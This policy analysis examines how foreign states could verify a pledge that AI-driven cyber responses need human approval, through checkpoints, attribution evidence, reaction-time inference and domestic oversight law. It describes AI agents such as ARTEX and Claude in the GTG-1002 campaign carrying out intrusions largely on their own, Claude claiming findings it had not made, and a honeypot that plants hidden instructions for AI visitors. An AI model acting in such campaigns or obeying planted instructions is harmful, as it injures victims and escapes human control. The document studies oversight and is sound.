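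One of Mittelsteadt's remedies is a hash, a short string that a mathematical function computes from the code. Any change to the code produces a completely different string, so an inspector can keep the hash and later check whether the code has changed, without storing A's secrets. But the check covers only the code that A presents, on the machine where A allows the comparison. Defensive software also changes constantly as its makers add ways to recognise new attacks, so an honest A would keep failing the check unless the inspectors hashed only the part that handles approval.

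Even if the owner is honest, testing cannot prove that the system has no way to act without approval. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can reveal a program's bugs but never prove that it has none, because nobody can try every possible input. B's engineers might trigger the wipe a thousand times and see the system wait for an officer's approval each time, but an overloaded queue or an expired certificate might still let the wipe through the next time.

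Mathematical proof can do better than testing when a program is small. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the code of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, behaves as its specification requires. A could commission a similar proof for the component that checks approvals. But the proof would cover only that component, and an AI agent with command-line access could erase a disk without ever calling it.

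### Proving that nothing happened

A claims that no response ever went out without approval, and arms inspectors have struggled to verify negative claims before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts how international nuclear safeguards once concentrated on the facilities that governments had declared, and inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In every case, the weapons programme was exposed or abandoned before the government had a bomb. But an undeclared response tool would be harder to find, because it fits on a laptop, while a secret nuclear plant is a building with workers and power lines.

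How far others can rely on a promise depends on what evidence a breach would leave. In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer be aimed at targets. They agreed on no means of checking this, and it is hard to see what an inspector would have checked, since the targets were data in guidance computers. The United States gave its Minuteman III missiles coordinates in the open ocean, because they needed some target to stay aligned. The former launch officer Bruce Blair often pointed out that crews could restore the old targets within seconds.

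The promise had one benefit, since a Minuteman launched by accident would have fallen into the sea. But it was very weak evidence of Russian conduct. Clinton repeatedly told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, and nobody could confirm or refute it. In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five recognised nuclear powers repeated the assurance, again without a way to check it.

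Vice-President Kamala Harris made a different kind of promise on 18 April 2022, committing the United States not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth to hit satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. A test that broke the American promise would leave a similar cloud, which governments and private companies that track objects in orbit would see and the United States could not remove. More than thirty other governments have since made the same commitment. The promise covers only destructive tests, which others can see, so the United States may still build and keep such missiles and test them without hitting anything.

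Human approval has the same weakness as the 1994 promise, because it depends on a setting inside a machine that an operator can change back in seconds. An external response has visible effects, as a satellite test does, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where a technology cannot be inspected effectively, states may do better to govern behaviour that others can observe. States would then learn of a violation only after the damage. Even then, C would not know whether A had broken its promise, because a wipe is a violation only if no human approved it.

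A can bring its pledge closer to the 2022 model by adding promises whose breach C would notice. Clause 5 of the draft, on notifying the country where the machine is, is one such promise. If the hosting firm finds two blank disks, no message from A arrives within 24 hours, and C can work out that A was responsible, then C can tell that A has broken clause 5, regardless of who approved the wipe. A promise never to delete data on foreign machines would be even easier to judge, but few governments with offensive cyber forces would make it.

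### Borrowing from proposals to verify AI agreements

One idea from research on international AI agreements suits A's system well. Mittelsteadt asks how an inspector could verify that a human decides when a military drone fires. No armed force would readily open all of the drone's software to inspectors, and even good engineers could not interpret much of it. He therefore divides the drone into parts. The owner keeps the sensitive parts closed, and inspectors assume that these contain AI. The part that releases the weapon is open to inspection, and commands can reach it only through a checkpoint, a short piece of code that accepts orders from approved sources and blocks the rest. If inspectors can trace every permitted order to a person, they can rule out an AI in the closed parts giving the order to fire, although the checkpoint could still let an AI supply the coordinates.

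In A's system, the closed part would hold the intrusion tools, the detection methods and the agent that plans responses. The agent would send a proposed wipe to the checkpoint, which would release it only with an officer's electronic signature. The checkpoint would contain no intrusion tools, so A could let B read its code, or publish it, without revealing much. It would also be small enough to verify with a mathematical proof. Of the proposals for verifying AI, this one does the most to ease the conflict between transparency and security.

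The checkpoint has two weaknesses when A applies it to cyber responses. First, it can establish that an order carried the officer's signature, but a script with access to the signing key could have added that signature. Second, a drone carries its weapons with it, whereas A can reach C from almost any computer with an internet connection, so a perfect checkpoint on one route would leave the others open. Mittelsteadt wrote his brief about mechanical systems, where an inspector can at least walk round the whole machine.

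Much of the later work relies on counting computing power, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as one of the most promising places to check on AI developers. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, along with buildings, electricity and cooling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the traffic between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They say that many of the technical tools still need building or testing, and they designed the layers for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, which is far more than the wipe in C needs.

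*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as a violation needs less computing power, the first ability inspectors lose is finding hidden facilities. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Even an advanced agent that plans responses would need far less equipment than a 10-megawatt data centre holds, so satellites could not help B find a second response system.

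Some of the individual techniques could still have a use on the checkpoint, where A has agreed to be open.

| Technique | Use on A's response system |
|---|---|
| Looking for AI chips (Mittelsteadt) | None, because a simple script on an ordinary processor can wipe a server |
| Sensing the radiation a processor emits, to detect unfamiliar code (Mittelsteadt) | Possible on a checkpoint machine whose code rarely changes, if the technique works outside the laboratory |
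| Measuring the power that chips use (Baker and colleagues) | None, because small tasks disappear in the margin of error |
| Tapping network traffic (Baker and colleagues) | Could count the responses that leave through the checkpoint, but would expose their targets and miss other routes |

The verification layers that rely on people carry over better than the technical ones. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would expose small-scale AI use, since few people need to know about it. They are more hopeful where a rule plainly affects most employees' daily work, and A's pledge could be such a rule. If A quietly stopped asking for approval, everyone on the duty roster would notice that the requests had stopped. Those officers could tell A's own overseers, but would probably go to prison for telling B.

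More access could in principle make up for missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many ideal solutions are not yet feasible and suggests physical inspections of data centres instead. This substitution fails for cyber responses, because access is what A can least safely give. Commercial tools may not be enough either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI, but it does not expect industry's tools to protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

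But B may not need certainty. Mittelsteadt uses the American official Paul Nitze's standard, under which verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time to respond. How much doubt a government will tolerate is a political choice, as Daley shows from the test-ban talks of 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and neither number was based on seismology. The two governments also had other differences, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. By Nitze's standard, B could tolerate one unapproved wipe of a rented server. It would need to know about a policy of automatic attacks on its power grid, but a policy leaves more traces than a single operation, in budgets, training and the memories of staff.

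Daley also recommends that rivals test verification methods together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A and B could start much smaller by building a checkpoint together and letting each other's engineers attack it. Neither would have to reveal any intrusion tools. B would learn that A has a working checkpoint, but not whether A sends its responses through it.

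## What can an attacked state tell from the traces of a response?

If A will not let other governments inspect its response system, they still have the traces a response leaves. After the wipe in C, the disks are blank, but the hosting firm may have a backup copy, logs from the machine that manages the servers, or records of connections to them. Investigators can use these to find out which state carried out the wipe and, separately, whether a person approved it.

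C's legal claim depends only on which state acted. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that a state is responsible for what its own organs do, whether a human or a machine performed the act. Once C can show that A's military wiped the servers, A cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. If a private company did the work, C might have to show that A had effective control of the operation, a demanding test. B, which is deciding whether to retaliate, cares more about whether a human approved the operation. Nayak and colleagues note that the leading scholarship on attribution assumes a human operator behind each action, so it offers B little help.

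### Which state did it?

To attribute an intrusion, investigators usually collect malicious code, server addresses and logs from the victim's network, and look for the same code, servers or habits in earlier intrusions. Intrusions that share enough of these features form a cluster, which analysts treat as the work of one group. Microsoft gives a cluster a provisional name beginning with "Storm" until it knows more about the group.

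Connecting a cluster to a government is harder. The attackers' habits sometimes help. In 2014 the security company FireEye found that a group it called APT28 had built 89 per cent of its malware samples between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Moscow time, and nearly all on weekdays. But the connection usually depends on intercepted messages or informants, which governments rarely disclose. An FBI advisory (2026) on intrusions into defence, communications and university networks credits its findings to "incident response and investigative techniques". A foreign government cannot check what "investigative techniques" covers.

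Clues can also mislead. Attackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics copied a fragment of a North Korean group's code into their malware, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Language is a weak clue, since an attacker can have an AI model write in another language. ZeroFox (2026) found that an attacker's toolkit contained partly AI-generated scripts in Russian, but no other sign of the author's nationality.

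C's investigation would also be harder because B's intruders were already using the two servers when A arrived. Microsoft's *One intrusion, two cyberattackers* (2026) describes a similar case in which responders containing one group found an unrelated one in the same network. The overlap obscured attribution and hid the full extent of the intrusion. C could easily conclude that B's intruders had wiped the servers themselves to cover their tracks.

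All this takes time, as the public record shows.

| Operation | When it became known | Who attributed it, and when | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, data theft and destruction | 24 November 2014 | FBI, to North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| NotPetya, destructive malware | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States, to Russia's military, 15 February 2018 | 233 days |
| Viasat, satellite internet outage | 24 February 2022 | EU, Britain and the United States, to Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 days |
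| ConnectWise, compromise of a backup service | 15 October 2026 | Microsoft, to a group aligned with the Chinese state, 21 October 2026 | 6 days |

These intervals are longer than the analysis itself takes, because governments often wait for allies before announcing their conclusions. The CIA had reportedly concluded by November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was behind NotPetya, three months before the White House said so publicly. But even the six days in the last row are far too long for B, which has to decide on its reply within hours.

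B knows that its own intruders were attacking A's substations through those two servers, so when both go blank in the middle of the operation, A is the obvious suspect. C does not know this and may spend months finding out what B guessed at once. B cannot explain its guess without admitting to the intrusion.

### The ARTEX attributions

The American documents on ARTEX from autumn 2026 show that two well-informed investigators can differ widely in what they are willing to say. ARTEX is an open-source program that tests a network's defences by attacking it, with AI agents doing most of the work. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after criminals and state hackers had adopted it, but copies still circulate.

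On 21 October, Microsoft assessed that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had compromised the software company ConnectWise and used ARTEX against its customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). In a 13 November alert on the same compromise, the FBI blamed various malicious actors and named no government, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). Four days later, a statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) mentioned "state-aligned hackers" without saying which state. On 25 November, Microsoft listed four Chinese and two North Korean groups that had used the tool.

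The FBI did not contradict Microsoft. Its alert covered several unrelated campaigns, and a police agency may have reason to withhold a name until it can prove the accusation in court. Microsoft was also selective. ThreatBook, a Chinese company, had claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and begun selling a version of it, but according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks. A government in C's position could cite Microsoft's attribution as evidence, but not as the position of the United States.

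Accounts of the damage also differ on a point that matters greatly to any government weighing its reply. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 customer organisations, and the FBI's statement of 17 November also describes attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to the alert of 13 November, the compromise enabled access to those organisations.

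Anyone can download ARTEX, so its use doesn't identify the attacker. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it with Chinese AI models, especially DeepSeek's, and attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards. Those advantages would attract attackers of any nationality.

On approval, the documents explain how the tool works but not what each user did with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) summarises Microsoft's description, in which the attacker defines the range of targets and one model divides the task into objectives that it can verify. Planning and working agents then attack in repeated cycles, and a reporting agent writes up the result for the attacker. An attacker who enters a single company's name has therefore chosen the target but not what the agents will do there, while one who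 enters a whole country's address range has also left the choice of victims to the software. The victims might see the same kind of traffic in either case.

The code was public and Microsoft's cloud services recorded much of the hostile traffic, two advantages that C would lack. The FBI's alert also drew on analysis of copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. A state's own response tool would be secret, and C would probably see it only once.

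### Signs of automation

Speed is the easiest sign of automation to see. In the attacks Microsoft attributed to Storm-0940, an automated run against 327 accounts produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in five days and peaked at 2,900 a minute. In another case, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a cloud vault in five minutes.

According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), Microsoft considers such bursts the most reliable sign of ARTEX. Its agents try variations in parallel, and when one succeeds, others immediately start the next stage. They also sometimes leave default labels in their web requests, which a careful attacker would change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view of these tools in general but warned that future ones may be designed for stealth.

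But speed shows only whether software or a person carried out the commands. An officer could spend an hour deciding whether to approve a wipe that software then performs in two seconds. The best evidence that fast operations can include human decisions comes from the AI company Anthropic.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) assesses with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators gave Claude about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, to approve the move from exploring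 a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the choice of data to take.

GTG-1002 was heavily automated, but people approved the steps that mattered most. A victim who saw several requests a second might well have concluded that no person was making decisions. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then within days corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

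Anthropic knew about the decision points because it runs the model and could study how the operators used it, which the victims could not do. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) gives a similar example, in which Microsoft worked with OpenAI to observe North Korean hackers using language models to research software flaws. If a state ran a model on its own computers, no outside company would have this kind of evidence. Several security researchers also complained that Anthropic published no technical details with which others could check its account. Anthropic sells the model, so it has a commercial interest in describing it as capable.

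Researchers have tried to recognise AI agents from the victim's side with honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research made a decoy that looked like a poorly protected server and hid instructions in the text that visitors would see. A language model may obey such instructions, which an ordinary script ignores. The researchers then measured how quickly the visitor replied, because a model can read and answer in a second or two, faster than a person. In three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, and eight visitors behaved like AI agents. *MIT Technology Review* reported in April 2025 that only two of the eight had also replied within the 1.5 seconds that the researchers took as typical of a model.

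Because so few of the visitors were agents, even a very accurate test could produce more false alarms than real detections. If timing alone had wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor in 100,000, it would have produced about 81 false alarms alongside the eight candidates. The researchers therefore needed the hidden instructions as well as the timing. Agents have become much more common since then, so an equally accurate test would now have a smaller share of false alarms. It would still show only what was typing, not whether anybody had approved the attack. C could use the method on A's wipe only if it happened to have a decoy on the servers that A chose.

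Working hours are becoming a less useful clue. Activity at all times of day suggests software, but it might equally suggest people working in shifts. A state that takes approval seriously would staff its desk through the night, so its approved responses could also come at any hour. Timing would help C only if C knew that A's approving officials went home at six, and a wipe then came from A at 02:14.

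Mistakes can reveal that an operation used a language model, but not whether a person approved it. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* describes a campaign in early 2026 that compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attackers' scripts showed clear signs of AI-assisted development, handled routine tasks and often failed in unusual environments. But people may well have run those scripts, and software that acts without approval may be a conventional script that makes no such mistakes.

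Mistakes in choosing targets are stronger evidence about control. If A's wipe also erased forty servers that had never sent a command to a substation, C would have reason to think that nobody had checked the list of targets. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) includes loss of operational control among seven "red flags" that should prompt a firm response from the affected state. But a careless officer could still have approved the wrong list. Interface judges operations that injure or kill people by their effects, regardless of the operator's intent, so a government need not know who approved such an operation before it protests.

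Nayak and colleagues try to assess human control more systematically. They score eleven operations that governments have attributed to states on five aspects of it, such as whether the operator could stop the system and whether anyone could audit its actions. The weighted total runs from 0 to 1. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, gets 0.44, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, gets 0.66. They describe the scores and weights as illustrative. Where public reports don't cover an aspect, they give it the lower score. A state that approved every step in secret could therefore score badly, so the total partly measures how much has become public.

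### What a fast reply proves

Reaction time is the best of these clues, because an official needs time to read a request and decide. B can also measure it fairly well, because it knows when its intruders sent their command to the substations and when the servers stopped answering, though it doesn't know when A noticed the command.

The following figures are invented to illustrate how much B could conclude. Suppose that before the wipe B thought there was a 20 per cent chance that any given response from A would lack human approval. Suppose also that half of unapproved responses arrive within a minute, compared with one in a hundred of those an officer has approved case by case. An approved response could be that fast if the officer had already chosen the servers and approved wiping them if they sent another command.

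Out of 1,000 responses, 200 would then be unapproved, and 100 of those would arrive within a minute. Eight of the 800 approved responses would also arrive within a minute. If B sees a response within a minute, the chance that nobody approved it is 100 out of 108, or about 93 per cent.

Now suppose A's pledge counts pre-authorisation as approval. Software that a minister authorised months ago can also reply at once, so a quarter of the responses A calls approved might arrive within a minute. There would then be 200 fast approved responses and the same 100 fast unapproved ones, so a fast reply would raise the chance that the response was unapproved only from 20 to 33 per cent.

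| What A counts as approval | Fast unapproved responses | Fast approved responses | Chance that a fast response was unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval only | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| Pre-authorisation as well | 100 | 200 | 33% |

A's wording affects how well others can check its pledge, because the same observation is strong evidence under one definition and weak evidence under the other. If A adopted clause 4 of the draft, which rules out pre-authorised deletion, B could apply the first row of the table to any wipe, but would have to apply the second row to a fast sinkholing operation.

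The result also depends on what B believed beforehand, so two governments could look at the same logs and disagree in good faith. An ally that started at 5 per cent would reach 72 per cent under the strict definition and 10 per cent under the loose one.

B can learn much less from a slow response. Under the strict definition, a response that takes longer than a minute lowers the chance that it was unapproved from 20 per cent to 11. A could also program its software to wait, say, twenty minutes before each wipe, and the timing would no longer be a clue. If A automated its responses to save time, it would lose that advantage by waiting. If A automated them to save staff, it would lose almost nothing.

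Repeated observations would help against a state that does not disguise its timing. If each unapproved response independently has an even chance of arriving within a minute, the chance that ten in a row all take longer is about one in a thousand. But B might see only a few of A's responses in a year.

### The 2015 promise on commercial espionage

Outsiders have tested a cyber promise once by counting intrusions over several years. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise allowed ordinary espionage. An investigator could see that Chinese hackers had copied a company's designs, but the theft broke the promise only if the Chinese government meant it to benefit Chinese companies.

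FireEye looked for the effect in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). It reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state, and found that they had compromised 262 networks since early 2013, 182 of them belonging to US organisations. The monthly number of compromises fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

It is unclear how much of the fall the promise caused, because FireEye's counts had been declining since the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. The company pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking and unusually direct pressure from Washington. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and was considering sanctions in the summer of 2015. FireEye also saw 13 Chinese groups break into company networks in the United States,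 Europe and Japan after the agreement.

Others doubted that the promise had stopped much. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the first on the following day. Another explanation for the fall in FireEye's figures is that China gave the work to more skilful hackers, who worked for its civilian intelligence service and were harder to detect. FireEye could count only compromises that had been discovered, so either better concealment or restraint would have lowered its figures. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

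The counts showed that Chinese intrusions had become fewer or quieter, and they gave governments shared facts to argue about. They could not show that the promise had caused the change, because too much else had happened at the same time.

A's pledge would be harder to measure by counting incidents. A Chinese intrusion into an American drug company was suspicious in itself, so a simple count was informative. A count of A's wipes would not show whether A had kept its pledge, because the pledge allows approved wipes. Someone would have to determine which responses were approved, and reaction times are the only outside evidence that comes close to showing this.

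A security company with customers in many countries could collect those times, as FireEye collected data on intrusions, and would see more of A's responses than B or C could alone. A cluster of replies too fast for any officer to have approved would be a reason to question A. The answer would be in A's logs, which an incident review could examine only if A agreed.

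## Can domestic law and overseers vouch for the approval?

State A will not open its logs to B or C, but its own law may give a judge, a commission or a parliamentary committee access to them. These overseers can order officials to produce records and explain them, which no foreign investigator can do. But they work for A's public, and B may doubt they would admit anything embarrassing.

Domestic law can still give B some evidence because it can make individual officials criminally liable. An official who breaks into a computer usually commits a crime at home unless a statute protects him, and the statute protects him only if he follows its procedure. The officer who wipes the two servers therefore has a personal reason to get approval first and keep proof of it, even if A's leaders do not care what B thinks. This reasoning fails if the statute permits almost anything, or if A's prosecutors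 would never charge him.

### Japan's commission

Japan has unusually strict published rules for action on foreign machines. Parliament passed them in May 2025, and they took effect on 1 October 2026. Police may break into a server that is taking part in an attack, and the Self-Defence Forces may join them in serious cases. Both may act only if the need is urgent and leaving the server alone risks serious harm to people or property. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's 2025 overview of the laws, they may, for example, delete the attacking program or change settings to lock the attacker out.

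Under guidelines that Japan's National Security Council adopted in December 2025, ministers first deliberate on a policy for the whole campaign of attacks. Before taking a measure on a foreign server, the police then consult the foreign minister, who checks that it complies with international law, and ask an independent commission to approve it. The prime minister appoints the commission's chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, leads it, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The ministers' policy alone would amount to pre-authorisation, but the commission approves the individual measure. The overview does not specify how many servers one measure may include.

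If there is no time to ask the commission, the police may act and notify it promptly afterwards, and it can then issue recommendations. The overview makes this exception only for the commission's approval, so the police must still consult the foreign minister first and act under the command of the head of the National Police Agency. In an emergency, Japan therefore waives independent approval but still requires a human decision. The amending bill also gives the power to individual officers whom the agency's head has judged competent. Software cannot meet that description, although an officer could presumably use software that suggests targets.

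The government's powers to collect communications data under the scheme begin on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, officers have to find hostile servers by other means, such as the incident reports that infrastructure operators have had to file since October.

The commission must report to parliament and publish a summary. The lower house amended the bill to specify the report's contents, including the number of requests for approval, approvals and after-the-fact notifications, with separate figures for the police and the Self-Defence Forces. Foreigners could use these figures to see how often officers act without prior approval, which they cannot learn from traces. If the commission reported 45 prior approvals and five notifications, readers would know that officers had used the emergency route for one measure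 in ten. If notifications later outnumbered approvals, readers would know that the emergency route had become the normal procedure. But the commission can count only the measures that officers disclose to it.

C would learn more about a particular case, because Japan's procedure includes notifying the administrator of the targeted computer, and the hosting firm could then tell its own government. Clause 5 of the draft pledge would commit a state to notifying that government directly, but Japan makes no such promise. *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (Ziegler, 2026) reported in late October that, after a rise in attacks, the Japanese government intended to disable attacking computers, so the procedure may soon face its first real tests.

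### Britain and the Netherlands check spying more closely than sabotage

British law divides the decision between a minister and a judge, but mainly when the aim is to collect information. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that hacks a computer to obtain communications or other data generally needs a warrant from a secretary of state. The warrant takes effect only once a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, has approved it. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant before the commissioner approves it, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide. The agency needs a warrant even for a computer abroad if its operators work from Britain.

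Wiping a server yields no information, so this rule does not cover it. For disruption abroad, the agencies can use section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a secretary of state authorise, without a judge's approval, acts overseas that would otherwise be unlawful at home. An authorisation can last six months and cover a described class of acts, which makes it a pre-authorisation. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported in 2015 that GCHQ held five of these class authorisations, covering activities including interference with computers.

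The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, inspects the use of section 7 afterwards and reports every year to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before publication. A foreign government learns that someone independent looks at the files, but nothing about a particular operation. The Commissioner's reports still have some credibility because he has embarrassed his own government. Court documents released in June 2019 disclosed that he had found MI5's handling of data collected under warrant "undoubtedly unlawful". That finding did not concern hacking, but his willingness to report a breach makes him easier to believe when he reports none.

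The Netherlands checks intelligence hacking before and after it happens. A three-member board, known by its Dutch initials TIB, reviews the minister's permission before the intelligence services break into a computer. At least two of the members must have served as judges. If the board finds the permission unlawful, it lapses, although in urgent cases the services may start before the board has ruled. A separate committee, the CTIVD, inspects what the services did.

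In July 2024 a temporary law moved some of the control over investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes from the TIB to the CTIVD. Attackers change servers often, and the services had complained that they could not keep up if each change needed a new permission. They can now add machines to an existing permission in more cases, while the CTIVD monitors the operation and can order them to stop. Because the services can add machines after the TIB has ruled, the TIB's approval is closer to a pre-authorisation than before.

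The TIB publishes how many permissions it reviewed and what share it rejected. The CTIVD publishes detailed reports and keeps state secrets in classified annexes. In June 2022 it ordered the services to delete five large datasets after a complaint by Bits of Freedom, a privacy group. Foreigners can therefore see that Dutch overseers sometimes rule against the intelligence services. However, the TIB reviews only intelligence gathering. The armed forces' Defence Cyber Command, which would carry out an attack on a foreign network during a military mission, acts under a separate government decision.

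So a state can require an independent check before its agencies read a foreign server and still let a minister decide alone to wipe it. This is because parliaments wrote these laws to protect privacy, mainly that of their own residents. Courts have begun to extend that protection to people abroad. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by German intelligence, and in September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights let two people living outside Britain rely on their rights against British interception. The hosting firm's customers in C might try the same argument about their lost data, but it is far from certain that a court would accept it.

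### What Congress hears within 48 hours

In the United States, the outside check on military operations comes after the event. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. According to *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020), the rule covers operations that are intended to have effects outside places where the United States is already fighting and that officials have judged to carry a medium or high risk of retaliation, detection or collateral effects. A wipe that could destroy other customers' data would probably qualify.

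The committees learn that an operation took place, but the notice need not name who approved it, and foreigners do not see the notice. The committees also receive quarterly briefings on the military's offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. If a senator asked who had approved a wipe, the answer would probably be classified. B could infer from the law that officials would take a risk by giving Congress a false account, but B would not know whether anybody had asked.

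American law on covert action is stricter about timing. The president must approve a covert action before it happens, and a written finding may not authorise one that has already taken place. In an emergency, officials may record the decision at the time and write the finding within 48 hours. This rule would invalidate the approval of the officer who signs at 02:20 for a wipe at 02:14. But in 2018 Congress classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which the covert-action rule does not cover.

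### Warrants that anyone can read

American courts have produced the best public evidence of human approval. On 9 April 2021 a magistrate judge in Texas signed the FBI's warrant to delete web shells from Microsoft Exchange servers. Four days later the Justice Department published the warrant and the agent's affidavit with some passages blacked out. Anyone could read what the FBI had told the judge about the infected machines and how it would remove the web shells, and check that the judge had signed before the public learned of the operation. These documents cover most of what the pledge asserts about a single response, which is that a person outside the executive had the power to refuse, decided in advance and had a written explanation of the plan.

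Judges have since approved similar operations against malware that the United States attributes to Russian and Chinese state hackers. Their authority comes from a rule of criminal procedure, amended in 2016, that lets one judge approve remote searches of damaged computers in five or more US judicial districts. The rule gives judges no power over servers in C. When the FBI disabled the Russian espionage tool Snake in May 2023, it acted on American computers and told foreign authorities about infected machines in their countries so they could deal with them.

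In practice, domestic and external operations are harder to separate. In August 2023 the FBI took control of the Qakbot botnet and sent infected computers a program that uninstalled the malware. About 200,000 of the more than 700,000 infected computers were in the United States, and the Justice Department acknowledged that the instruction went to machines there "and elsewhere". Partner governments, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, took part, but an American judge could not have consented on behalf of every country where a computer received the program.

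French authorities and the security company Sekoia handled this better in 2024, when they set out to remove a spying program called PlugX. Sekoia controlled a server that infected machines around the world were contacting, and it could have told all of them to delete the malware. Instead, it asked each government to decide for its own territory, and about ten took part in the clean-up. The United States removed PlugX from some 4,200 American computers under its own warrants. Each government could verify the approval that concerned it. The method needs time and cooperation, so it suits cleaning up a botnet much better than responding to an ongoing attack on substations.

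Companies can also use their home courts against attackers abroad. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) describes how Google obtained court authorisation to take down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, a large network that hid its users' traffic behind other people's connections. A state that can stop an attack through its own registrars and courts gets a public record of approval without accessing a foreign machine.

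### The August 2026 memorandum

Donald Trump's memorandum on vetted companies, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), covers operations against foreign criminal groups. Two programme directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operations package and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum does not specify whether anyone else may approve such an operation.

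The companies have their own reasons to insist on the signature. Raghavan and colleagues explain that American anti-hacking law makes it a crime for a company to break into an attacker's computers, and that the company remains liable if an AI agent does it. The memorandum places the programme within federal investigations, which the law exempts, but a company that acted without written approval would risk losing that protection. The two departments may also require the company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. A foreign government can read about these incentives in a public document.

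Other parts of the memorandum would worry B and C. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the memorandum has a classified annex, which the programme's workflow must follow. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a package must list each machine or may just describe a gang's infrastructure. The programme's coordinating centre must also use automation "wherever appropriate". The memorandum's other requirements still apply, so software may not replace the directors' approval, but it could prepare packages faster than two people can read them.

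The memorandum presumes that a foreign criminal group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If B's intruders were mistaken for an ordinary criminal gang, an American company could lawfully disrupt them, and B would see this as an American attack on its agents. A company that discovers it has exceeded its approved limits must stop and notify the government, but the listed examples of such mistakes all concern Americans or machines in the United States.

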